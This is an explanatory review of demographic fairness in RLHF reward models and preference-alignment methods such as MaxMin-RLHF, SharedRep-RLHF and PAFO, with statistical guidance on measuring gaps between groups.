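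Elle's other test uses a fixed prompt that asks for the greatest thing ever, and scores single words or word fragments as answers. Fragments found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in the mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The zero is not a problem here, but the words differ in meaning as well as dialect, so a word like "Calculate" could score low because it is an odd answer to the question in any dialect.

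### Values that come with the starting model

Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model, adding a layer that outputs a single number, and training it on preference pairs. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the starting model's character remains after this process in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

They gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared how the models ranked a large set of possible one-word answers. Ranks within a prompt don't depend on the zero point or scale of each model's scores, so they can be compared fairly across models. Psychologists had already sorted the words into two categories, agency (success, skill, freedom) and communion (love, family, friendship).

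Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing ever, as it should if the rankings reflect values. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. Both families ranked communion words highly. On average, the Gemma models' top ten answers included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' top ten included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

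The same difference appears in the language models before any reward training. Llama's own probabilities favour agency words and Gemma's favour communion words, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the raw pretrained ones. The researchers also ran the policy formula backwards. If someone had produced model 2 by training model 1, the reward they used must have been

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

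The researchers weighted each word's implied reward by how likely the models were to produce it, so that words neither model would use didn't dominate the list. When they compared a small Llama model with a small Gemma model, "Freedom" had the highest implied reward of 85,517 entries in the direction from Gemma to Llama, and "Love" had the second lowest. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

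Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data can remove this difference by training their own reward models from one Gemma and one Llama model, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the two models close together. Models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, leaned even further towards communion than Gemma, and 100,000 pairs did not close that gap. Two GRM models by other developers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method is designed to preserve some of the starting model's abilities and may also preserve its leanings.

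Some differences between reward models have nothing to do with values in the pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of training text. Reward models built on the five copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models built on different copies were each used to pick the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. The contrast that Christian and colleagues found between Llama and Gemma is harder to attribute to chance, because it recurs across many model sizes and versions.

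Their results don't identify any group of people whose views the models favour. Ranking "freedom" above "love" would disadvantage a group only if its members preferred answers that stress communion, and one-word answers are very different from the advice people ask chatbots for. The results may, however, explain why the two GRM models in the audit by Li and colleagues had different agreement disparities despite being trained on the same preference data. To test this, researchers could train reward models from several starting models on one set of preference pairs and compare each group's agreement rate.

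## Which groups prefer the trained model's answers?

Users see the policy's answers, not the reward model's scores, so a group can fare much better or worse than its agreement rate suggests. This is partly because of the starting model, as in the 80/20 example, and partly because an agreement rate counts every pair of answers equally, while training pushes the policy towards the few answers with the highest scores.

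Suppose a prompt has 40 possible answers. The reward model ranks 39 of them exactly as group B does, but gives its highest score to the answer group B likes least. Of the 780 pairs of answers, the model misorders only the 39 that include this answer, so its agreement rate with group B is 95%. Suppose also that group A ranks the answers as the model does, except that group A's favourite is the answer the model ranks last. The agreement rate with group A is also 95%, so the agreement disparity is zero. But a policy that always gave the top-scoring answer would give group A its second choice and group B its last.

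The training algorithm can also weight groups unequally. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) analyses this in group relative policy optimisation, which compares each sampled answer's reward with the average of the samples and divides the difference by their standard deviation. If answers either pass or fail, and a share $\rho$ of them pass by a group's standards, the average size of that group's training signal is proportional to $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$. A group that likes half of the answers then gets five times the signal of a group that likes 1% of them, even if both supplied the same number of records. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces this imbalance, since the ratio would otherwise be 25, although the paper attributes the imbalance to that division.

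### Win rates and opponents

The direct test is to show a group's members two policies' answers to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. The win rate of policy $\pi$ against an opponent $\pi'$ for group $g$ is

$$W_g(\pi,\pi') = P(g \text{ prefers } y \text{ to } y'), \qquad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; y' \sim \pi'(\cdot \mid x)$$

with ties counting as half a win. The worst-group score is then $\min_g W_g$, and the spread is $\max_g W_g - \min_g W_g$.

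In the 80/20 example, with $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that gives each answer half the time, the trained policy gives answer $a$ 74% of the time. Against an opponent that gives $a$ with probability $q$, group A's win rate is $0.5 + 0.4(0.74 - q)$ and group B's is $0.5 - 0.4(0.74 - q)$. The factor is 0.4 because each group chooses its usual preference 90% of the time, 40 points more often than a coin toss would.

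| How often the opponent gives $a$ | Group A's win rate | Group B's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (group B's ideal policy) | 75.6% | 24.4% |
| 50% (the starting model) | 59.6% | 40.4% |
| 74% (the same policy) | 50% | 50% |
| 90% (group A's ideal policy) | 43.6% | 56.4% |

Every row uses the same trained policy, but it appears to favour group A against the first two opponents and group B against the last. A win rate against the starting model measures which group gained from training. If the starting model already favoured one group, equal win rates would mean the advantage remained.

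The two win rates in each row add up to 100% because the groups want opposite things. If training also improves something that both groups value, such as accuracy, both win rates can exceed 50%.

### The alignment gap

Chakraborty and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of opponent. Let $r_u$ be the reward that describes group $u$'s choices, and let $F_u(\pi)$ be the usual training objective, penalty included, with that reward. If $\pi_u$ is the best policy for group $u$ alone, the alignment gap of a shared policy $\pi$ is

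$$\mathrm{Gap}_u(\pi) = F_u(\pi_u) - F_u(\pi)$$

For this objective, the gap equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u)$, so it is zero only if the shared policy is the one the group would have got on its own. In the 80/20 example, the policy that gives $a$ 74% of the time has a gap of 0.10 for group A and 1.16 for group B. A policy that gave both answers equally often would have a gap of 0.51 for each group.

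Reward scores have no fixed zero, but that doesn't affect this comparison, because adding a constant to a group's rewards changes both terms by the same amount. It would affect a ratio such as the one in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), which divides a group's welfare under its own best fixed policy by its welfare under the deployed policy. A value of 1 means the group lost nothing by sharing a policy. This ratio works for ratings on a fixed scale, but adding a constant to Bradley–Terry rewards would change the result.

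Both measures require an auditor to know each group's reward and its best policy. Most experiments, including those by Chakraborty and colleagues, report win rates instead.

### What makes the gap large

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on the alignment gap when developers train a single reward model on everyone's choices. The argument has three steps. First, pooling moves the learned choice probabilities away from each group's own. Second, Bradley–Terry probabilities can change only so fast as the reward's parameters change, so a difference in probabilities implies a minimum difference in the rewards. Third, different rewards have different best policies, and the training objective falls at least quadratically as a policy moves away from the group's best one. Put together, these steps give

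$$\mathrm{Gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2 L_\pi D^2}\,\big[\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))\big]^2$$

Here $\eta(u)$ is group $u$'s share of the feedback, and $\epsilon$ is the distance between group $u$'s choice probabilities and those of some comparison group, minus the comparison group's distance from the next most different group. $D$ is the maximum size of the features that the reward is built from, $\lambda_\psi$ measures how well those features tell answers apart, and $L_\pi$ is 1 divided by the smallest probability the policy gives to any answer. The published theorem omits the square on the bracket, but the proof produces it. Since the bracket is less than 1, the correct bound is weaker than the printed one.

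The bracket grows with a group's distinctiveness and shrinks as its share of the data rises. In the 80/20 example $\epsilon$ is 0.8, so the bracket is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ for group B and $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ for group A. These values equal the distances from the pooled rate of 74% to group B's rate of 10% and group A's rate of 90%. Because the bracket is squared, the bound is 16 times as high for group B as for group A, close to the true ratio of the gaps, about 11.

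The bound gives very little information about the size of the gap. A language model that can give a million different answers must give at least one of them a probability of a millionth or less, so $L_\pi$ is at least a million and the bound is close to zero. When three groups all differ equally from one another, $\epsilon$ is zero and the bound gives no information, even though pooling would leave each group with a gap.

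Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for a single reward, but the policy their own method produces has the same limitation. If two groups have different ideal policies, any shared policy leaves at least one of them with a gap.

### How MaxMin-RLHF works

The MaxMin-RLHF method first finds the groups, then trains the model for whichever group is worst off. It does the grouping with a version of expectation-maximisation that assigns each annotator to exactly one group, the one whose reward model makes that annotator's recorded choices, taken together, most probable.

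If one model gives each of an annotator's ten choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.4, the ten choices together are about 270 times as probable under the first model. When groups differ this much, a modest number of choices per person is enough to infer which group each person belongs to. The method requires the number of groups and a record of which choices came from the same person, but it doesn't require anyone's group label.

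The second stage trains one policy for

$$\max_\pi \min_u F_u(\pi)$$

In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. A different group may have the lowest in the next round.

Finding the group with the lowest reward requires comparing scores from different reward models, but people's choices between answers don't determine where each model's zero lies. In the 80/20 example, suppose each group's reward is 2.2 for its preferred answer and 0 for the other. The policy then gives the two answers equally often. If training group A's reward model happened to add 1 to all its scores, group A would look better off, and the policy would give $a$ only 27% of the time, although nobody's choices had changed. Developers could avoid this by minimising the largest alignment gap instead, because the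 added constants cancel.

### The MaxMin-RLHF experiments

A small experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, to continue film reviews. A simulated majority (80%) wanted positive reviews and a minority (20%) wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long-winded text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was positive and short. These preferences were fairly easy to reconcile, since a review can satisfy both.

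The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and three pairs of groups with opposing preferences. GPT-4 simulated all the annotators. In the first pair, one group wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on different mixtures of these two groups and measured its accuracy on each group. The last column below shows the average of the two accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the annotators.

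| Ratio of annotators | Larger group | Smaller group | Simple average | Weighted by share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

The model's accuracy for the smaller group falls by 22 percentage points when the ratio of group sizes goes from 1:1 to 2:1, and by only 7 more when it goes from 2:1 to 10:1. A developer who tested the 10:1 model on a representative sample of annotators would measure 69% accuracy, as good as with equal groups, even though accuracy for the smaller group had dropped from 70% to 42%.

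The researchers then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers to 50 prompts with the original Tulu2-7B's answers, judging on behalf of each group in turn. Each cell shows the two groups' win rates in percent. The first group is the larger one in the 10:1 column.

| What the two groups want | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple or expert-level answers | 57.5 and 60.0 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 55.1 and 45.1 |
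| Concise or informative answers | 54.5 and 56.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 54.0 and 46.0 |
| Friendly or unfriendly answers | 57.8 and 55.6 | 55.9 and 52.6 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

When a single reward was trained on data that favored the larger group 10 to 1, the smaller group in every pair would have preferred the original model. For the first pair, MaxMin-RLHF raises the worst-group score from 45.1% to 57.5% and narrows the gap between the two groups from 10 points to 2.5.

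But the MaxMin-RLHF policies seem to have learned from equal numbers of annotators in each group, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 column. The gains there are much smaller, at 8 points for the people who want expert-level answers and between 1 and 3 points for everyone else. With 50 prompts, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives strong evidence that imbalance hurts the smaller group, but only weak evidence that MaxMin-RLHF would help.

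It is also odd that one policy could please both people who want friendly answers and people who want unfriendly ones. If the two groups disagreed about every comparison, their win rates would add up to 100%, but under MaxMin-RLHF they add up to 113%. GPT-4 presumably favored some general quality in the answers whichever group it was playing, and real people with such opposite tastes might not do the same.

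### Group Robust Preference Optimization

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to direct preference optimisation. The method's abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for group relative policy optimisation. The method adds the user's group to the prompt and minimises the largest of the groups' losses. After each training example, the algorithm increases the weight of that example's group in proportion to the loss, so groups with persistently high losses count more in training.

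Ramesh and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, using survey answers from people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The model had to prefer each country's most common answer to another answer picked at random. The method improved both loss and accuracy for the worst-off country, compared with the same training without group weights. The algorithm put the most weight on the two countries whose answers the model already predicted worst before this stage, a weakness the researchers trace to the pretrained model. Giving more weight to countries with less data would not have targeted this problem.

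Losses have a fixed zero, but their lowest possible value depends on how consistent a group's choices are. The lowest possible average loss is 0.33 for a group whose members choose one way 90% of the time, and 0.67 for a group that splits 60/40. The algorithm could therefore keep adding weight to a group whose loss is high only because its members' choices are inconsistent, leaving less weight for groups it could still help. Ramesh and colleagues offer a version that balances the worst case against the average, but they leave open how to choose the balance.

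Putting the group in the prompt doesn't guarantee that every group benefits equally. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trained models to answer survey questions as members of particular groups, with the same training budget for each. With all four starting models, direct preference optimisation improved the match to the group's own answers more for Democrats than for Republicans and more for women than for men. The study found no clear difference by education or income.

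### When the worst-off group is small

MaxMin-RLHF trains each group's reward model only on that group's records. The bound on each model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so for a group that supplied 1% of the data, the bound is about ten times as large as it would be with the whole dataset. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities. The minority's scores fell steadily as its share of the data shrank, and it needed about 20% of the data for its scores to come near the majority's.

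Their alternative assumes that groups share some tastes. They write group $u$'s reward as

$$r_u(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y),\, B\,w_u \rangle$$

where $\phi$ is the language model's internal description of the prompt and answer. The matrix $B$ turns this description into a few shared traits and is learned from everyone's choices, while $w_u$ contains group $u$'s weights on those traits. A small group's records then need to determine only a few weights (2 or 16 in the main experiments) instead of a whole reward model.

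The paper's error bound for this method depends only on the total number of records, not on how many each group supplied. That can't be right as stated, because the data barely constrain the weights of a group with almost no records. Still, estimating a few weights should take much less data than estimating a full reward.

The researchers tested the method on two tasks, using scoring formulas in place of people. In the film review task, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority's score was 70% positivity and 30% brevity. In the school maths task, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%. The majority gave the rest to brevity, and the minority gave it to a Socratic style of guiding questions. The opponent was a MaxMin policy trained on the true scoring formulas. An extended version of the paper, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), reports win rates for the majority as well. Each cell shows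 the change from MaxMin-RLHF to SharedRep-RLHF, in percent.

| Minority's share | Reviews: minority | Reviews: majority | Maths: minority | Maths: majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 21.4 → 25.3 | 26.7 → 21.3 | 19.9 → 29.7 | 1.9 → 7.3 |
| 5% | 25.2 → 26.0 | 34.3 → 15.4 | 4.9 → 25.3 | 30.4 → 9.5 |
| 10% | 28.3 → 31.8 | 40.1 → 32.0 | 11.4 → 28.9 | 4.7 → 8.2 |
| 15% | – | – | 30.5 → 24.9 | 10.4 → 7.9 |
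| 20% | 24.0 → 31.5 | 16.5 → 26.0 | 31.7 → 22.8 | 3.2 → 8.2 |

All of these win rates are below 50% because the opponent learned from the true scores. They can't be compared with the 60% that MaxMin-RLHF achieved against an untrained model.

SharedRep-RLHF helps the minority in every test where the minority's share is 10% or less. At 15% and 20% in the maths task, MaxMin-RLHF does better, presumably because the minority has enough data of its own and the shared traits hurt performance. The maths results are also erratic. Under MaxMin-RLHF, a 5% minority does far worse than a 1% minority, despite having five times as much data. Some of these differences probably come from chance in the training runs.

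The minority's gain sometimes comes with a loss for the majority. In the maths task with a 5% minority, the minority's win rate rises by 20 points and the majority's falls by 21. In the review task, the majority's win rate falls in three of the four settings.

With a 5% minority, the majority's win rate falls from 34% to 15%, but its average score on the same reviews rises from 0.567 to 0.670. This can happen because a win rate doesn't measure how much better or worse an answer is. Suppose the opponent always scores 0.85. A policy that scores 0.9 on 34% of prompts and 0.4 on the rest wins 34% of the time and averages 0.57. A second policy that scores 0.9 on 15% of prompts and 0.63 on the rest wins only 15% of the time but averages 0.67. Most people would probably prefer the second policy, so a report on group win rates should include average scores where they exist.

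Average scores are harder to compare between groups. In a third test, on ordinary dialogue, the minority cared only about helpfulness and the majority mostly about harmlessness. The extended paper treats the majority as the worse-off group because its average score is negative. But the helpfulness and harmlessness scores came from separate reward models, and there is no reason to assume that zero means the same thing on both. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that choices don't determine the constant added to each group's reward. They set it by restricting the mathematical form of the reward, but this is a convention and gives no information about how well off anyone is.

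### Do personalised reward models solve the problem?

A personalised reward model takes information about the user as an input, so it can rank the same two answers differently for different people. In principle, it could serve every group well. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that such models still predict unusual tastes less accurately than common ones.

The experiments used two sets of simulated users, each with 20 training choices. The first, Personal-LLM, has 100 users whose tastes are mixtures of ten existing reward models. The settings make these mixtures so lopsided that most users follow a single reward model almost exactly. The minority is the 15% of users whose choices the other users share least. The second, DSP, has 500 users who each prefer one of five styles. The business and academic styles are preferred by 85% of users in total, and the other three by 5% each.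 The table shows accuracy in percent for the minority and the majority.

| Reward model | Personal-LLM: minority | Majority | DSP: minority | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No user information | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Variational Preference Learning | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| Group Preference Optimization | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| Personalized RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
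| Personalized RLHF, minority reweighted | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

For DSP's minorities, two of the three personalised methods score within a couple of points of a model that knows nothing about the user. Both do worse than it for the minority in Personal-LLM. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which still adds up everyone's choices, so common tastes dominate it.

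PAFO, the paper's own method, starts with a personalised model trained on everyone and makes specialists by training a separate copy further on each minority group. It then trains a single final model to reproduce both the recorded choices and the choice probabilities of whichever specialist matches the user's group. The final model sees the user's identity and past choices but not their group.

The specialists show how much accuracy is possible for the minority, reaching 86.7% in Personal-LLM and 82.7% in DSP, but their accuracy for the majority falls to 74.5% and 49.4%. The final model achieves only about a third of the specialists' gain for minorities, but it is slightly more accurate for the majority than Personalized RLHF.

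Zhao and colleagues say that simpler remedies help minorities but hurt the majority. Their results support this only for DSP. In Personal-LLM, giving minority users more weight helped both groups, and PAFO beat this reweighting for the minority by 5 of 300 test choices. They tried weights of only 1.1 to 1.3, although equalising the two groups' total influence in Personal-LLM would take a weight of nearly 6. Stronger reweighting might have performed better against PAFO, or might have hurt the majority more.

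A simpler approach is to give each group its own reward model and keep the models separate. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) do this in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* and call their method Preference-Aware RLHF. They simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers and collected 971 choices on 20 prompts. They then clustered the raters by the answers they chose and fitted a simple statistical model to each cluster.

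| Group | One pooled model | Separate models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mode 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Mode 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Mode 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Everyone | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Highest minus lowest | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The gap narrows and every group gains, but the baseline is very weak. Choosing at random would have scored higher overall than the pooled model, with no gap between groups. The paper describes Mode 1 as the majority and the other two as minorities, yet the simulation had 20 raters of each type, so the experiment can't show that larger groups dominate training. Mode 1 also goes from best served to worst served, a change that the size of the gap doesn't show.

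### What the methods need to know, and who pays

The methods ask for different information about people, both during training and afterwards.

| Method | Needed for training | Needed from each user afterwards | Can answers or rankings differ by user? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Which choices came from the same person, and the number of groups | Nothing | No |
| Group Robust Preference Optimization | The group behind each choice | Their group | Yes |
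| SharedRep-RLHF | The group behind each choice, or clusters | Nothing | No |
| PAFO | Each user's group | Their identity and past choices | Yes |
| Preference-Aware RLHF | Which choices came from the same person, and the number of groups | Enough past choices to pick a reward model | Yes |

Clustering can group people without asking for their religion or politics, but it works best when groups differ sharply. MaxMin-RLHF sorted all its simulated users correctly after four rounds, but GPT-4 played those users, following opposite instructions for different groups. The clusters in Preference-Aware RLHF matched the true groups only moderately, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.44 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match). If a method puts some of a minority's members in the majority's cluster, the worst-group score can be good even when the model serves those people badly.

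Whether one group can gain without another losing depends mainly on whether they have to share an answer. MaxMin-RLHF and SharedRep-RLHF train one policy for everyone, so if two groups disagree about every comparison, any rise in one group's win rate lowers the other's by the same amount. Both groups can gain only where their preferences overlap, such as when both like short reviews. The remaining methods can treat users differently, so opposed groups compete only for influence on the model during training. That competition can still do harm, as when majority accuracy collapsed under PAFO's specialists.

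Personalised methods have the best results on this point, but the evidence covers only their reward models. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Gopinadh and colleagues trained a policy, so nobody has checked whether the minority users in their simulations would prefer answers from a policy trained with the more accurate reward models.

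## When is a measured gap between groups real?

A reward model that serves ten groups equally well will still appear to serve some better than others, because each group's agreement rate comes from a limited sample. Suppose the true agreement rate is 65% for every group, and researchers test each group on 400 independent pairs. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in one group's rate, is

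$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{400}} \approx 0.024$$

or 2.4 points. The agreement disparity uses only the highest and lowest of the ten rates, which tend to be the ones that chance has moved furthest. With ten groups, the highest rate exceeds the lowest by about 3.1 standard errors on average. So the expected disparity is about 7 points, although the true disparity is zero. The lowest rate averages about 61%, so the worst-group score also looks worse than it should.

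With three groups instead of ten, the expected disparity would be 4 points. An audit that compares ten religions and three genders will therefore tend to find a larger gap between religions than between genders, even if the model is equally fair on both.

RISE-Judge, one of the nine reward models that Li and colleagues audited, has a gap of 10.1 points by religion. Its p-value is 0.22, so differences at least this strong would appear about one time in five if religion made no difference. FsfairX has almost the same gap, 10.0 points, but a p-value of about one in 20 million. The p-values can differ this much because the test (Pearson's chi-squared) uses data from every group, but the gap depends on only two. Three Sikh participants can create a large gap but hardly affect the test, while a small difference between the 711 non-religious and 458 Christian participants does affect it. FsfairX's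 p-value is evidence of some difference between religions, but it doesn't show that the true gap is close to 10 points.

### Correcting for chance

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common ways of summarising differences between groups, including the highest result minus the lowest. All six overstated the true differences in simulations. For one of them, the variance, the size of the error is known, so researchers can subtract it. If $Y_k$ is the result for group $k$, $\bar{Y}$ is the average of the $K$ results and $\hat\sigma_k$ is each result's standard error, the corrected variance is

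$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (Y_k - \bar{Y})^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat\sigma_k^2$$

Suppose the ten groups' agreement rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, so their variance is 9. Chance contributes 2.4², or about 5.7, of that. This leaves 3.3, so the true rates have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points.

The usual way to put an interval around this estimate is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement and recalculates the estimate each time. But each new sample adds chance error to the error already in the original data. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true results, the ordinary 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even with the correction above. Subtracting the error from both rounds of sampling, roughly twice the original correction, fixed the problem.

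The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on American census data to predict who earned over $50,000. The uncorrected intervals indicated that its true positive rate differed by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero. But the corrected variance doesn't show which group the model serves badly, so it can't replace the results for each group.

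### The agreement ceiling

Gaps can also arise even when a model predicts every group as well as possible. If 90% of one group's members choose the same answer in each pair, and only 60% of another group's members do, a model that predicts both majorities perfectly will match 90% of the first group's choices and 60% of the second's. The 30-point gap comes entirely from the second group's members disagreeing with each other more.

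The highest agreement rate any model could reach with group $g$ is its agreement ceiling. If $p$ is the share of the group's members who choose the first answer in a pair, the ceiling is the average over pairs of the larger share:

$$c_g = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(p,\,1-p)\big]$$

A fairer comparison uses each group's shortfall, $c_g - \alpha(g)$, where $\alpha(g)$ is its agreement rate. Suppose $c_g$ is 90% for the first group and 60% for the second, and a model matches 80% of the first group's choices and 58% of the second's. The shortfall is 10 points for the first group and 2 for the second, even though the raw gap of 22 points suggests that the model neglects the second group.

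In the 80/20 example, both groups have a ceiling of 90%, so the shortfalls are 0 points for group A and 80 for group B. The corrected figures still show the full conflict between the groups, and no single ranking could bring both shortfalls to zero.

A small shortfall can hide a minority within the group. If a 60/40 split comes from two factions that each answer consistently, rather than from individuals who change their answers, a model that knew each person's views could match every choice. Asking the same people the same question more than once helps tell these cases apart.

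Estimating a ceiling requires several members of the same group to judge the same pairs. Counting how many annotators side with their own majority gives too high a figure, because the majority partly reflects chance. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* avoids this by splitting the annotators: the 2026 study uses one half to estimate the ceiling and the other half to score the model. But a majority of a few people is often the wrong one, so checking its predictions against the other half can give too low a figure. With five annotators per pair, the two estimates average:

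| Group's true split on each pair | True ceiling | Share siding with the majority of all five | Majority of three, checked on the other two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90/10 | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 70% | 53% |
| Difference between ceilings | 30 points | 20 points | 35 points |

*TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which five designers compared AI-generated graphics, reports a ceiling of 74.1%. The paper describes this as one rater's accuracy against the majority of the other four, but its formula also counts the rater's own vote in the majority. Five people choosing by coin toss would score 69% on that formula. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) also warns that ceilings are estimates and that models may exceed them.

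More raters per item reduce both errors. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that individual raters of text agreed poorly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.24 (1 would mean identical ratings). It recommends three or four raters per item for moderate reliability and about nine for good reliability. An audit would need that many from each group. PRISM rarely has enough raters per item because participants wrote their own prompts, so nobody knows how much of its measured gaps comes from different ceilings.

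Keeping only strong preferences would not solve the problem. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared one annotator's choice with the others' on HelpSteer3 pairs where the others all agreed about the better answer. That annotator agreed with the others only 3.65 points more often when they expressed strong preferences than when they expressed weak ones.

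### Many pairs from few people

The standard error of 2.4 points assumed 400 independent pairs. In practice, one person supplies many of them. If the reward model predicts that person's taste poorly, it will probably get many of their pairs wrong. Pairs from one prompt are even more closely related, because anyone who rates $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$ must also rate $a$ above $c$.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. If each person supplies $n$ pairs and $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's successes on two pairs from the same person, the design effect is

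$$D = 1 + (n-1)\rho$$

Suppose 20 people in each group supply 20 pairs each, and $\rho$ is 0.1. Then $D$ is 2.9, so each group's 400 pairs contain as much information as 138 independent ones. The standard error rises from 2.4 to 4.1 points, and the expected gap between ten equally served groups rises from 7 points to about 12.5. A measured gap of 10 points would then be smaller than the gap that chance alone usually produces.

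This affects the published p-values too, because Li and colleagues applied the chi-squared test to pooled pairs. If pairs from the same person are positively correlated, differences look more significant than they are. Even without a correction for this, RISE-Judge's gap by religion wasn't significant.

Clustered resampling deals with this by drawing people instead of pairs. Each time it draws a person, it includes all of that person's pairs, so the interval reflects how much people differ. The method still needs enough people to draw from. With three Sikh participants, there are only ten different possible samples, and none of them can show what a fourth participant would have preferred.

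Researchers can test whether chance could explain a gap by shuffling the group labels among people, keeping each person's pairs together, and recalculating the highest rate minus the lowest. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how often chance produces a gap at least as large as the measured one. This method accounts for the number of groups and for repeated judgements by the same person.

A multilevel model estimates the sources of variation together. For a pair judged by person $i$ in group $g$ on prompt $x$, it might be

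$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{agreement}) = \mu + u_g + v_i + w_x$$

where $\mu$ is the overall level and the other terms are adjustments for the group, the person and the prompt. (The logit turns a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit.) The model moves uncertain group results towards the average. Suppose the true group rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, and one small group scores 10 points below average with a standard error of 4. The data get a weight of $2^2/(2^2+4^2) = 0.2$, so the estimate becomes 2 points below average. This reduces false alarms, but it can also make a badly served small group look almost normal. Readers need the group's raw result and its interval as well.

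Win rates are also imprecise when they are measured on few prompts. For a win rate near 50%, measured once on each of 50 prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/50}$, or about 7 points, and a 95% interval extends about 14 points either way. This applies to the MaxMin-RLHF win rates, whose largest improvement over a single reward trained on equal groups was 8 points. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 625 prompts. Asking a simulated judge about the same 50 prompts many times would not reduce it that far, because the results would still depend on which prompts the researchers happened to choose.

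### Can a language model stand in for a group?

Simulated annotators are cheap, so a study can use enough of them to remove most sampling error. But if the simulation misrepresents the group, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without correcting that bias.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four language models from 2023 with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. Wang and colleagues also asked people outside each group to imitate its members. On a question about life in the group, the models' answers were often closer to these imitations than to what members wrote about themselves. This was true in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. The models' answers also varied less than those of real group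 members. On tasks such as labelling toxic text, which are closer to preference annotation, Wang and colleagues found no such tendency to resemble outsiders.

Newer models still produce too little variety. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, used choices between pairs of policy proposals by 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians. They gave language models a description of each person and had the models make the same choices. They used the choices to place people and proposals on a map, with people who chose alike close together. In the main comparisons, the simulated people's positions had only 0.4% to 10.5% of the variance of the real people's.

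Swapping the order of the two proposals changed 12% to 31% of the simulated choices. On a held-out set of Chilean choices, the models matched the real person's choice 53% to 61% of the time. Predicting that each person would choose the proposal more popular among other Chileans was correct 68% of the time.

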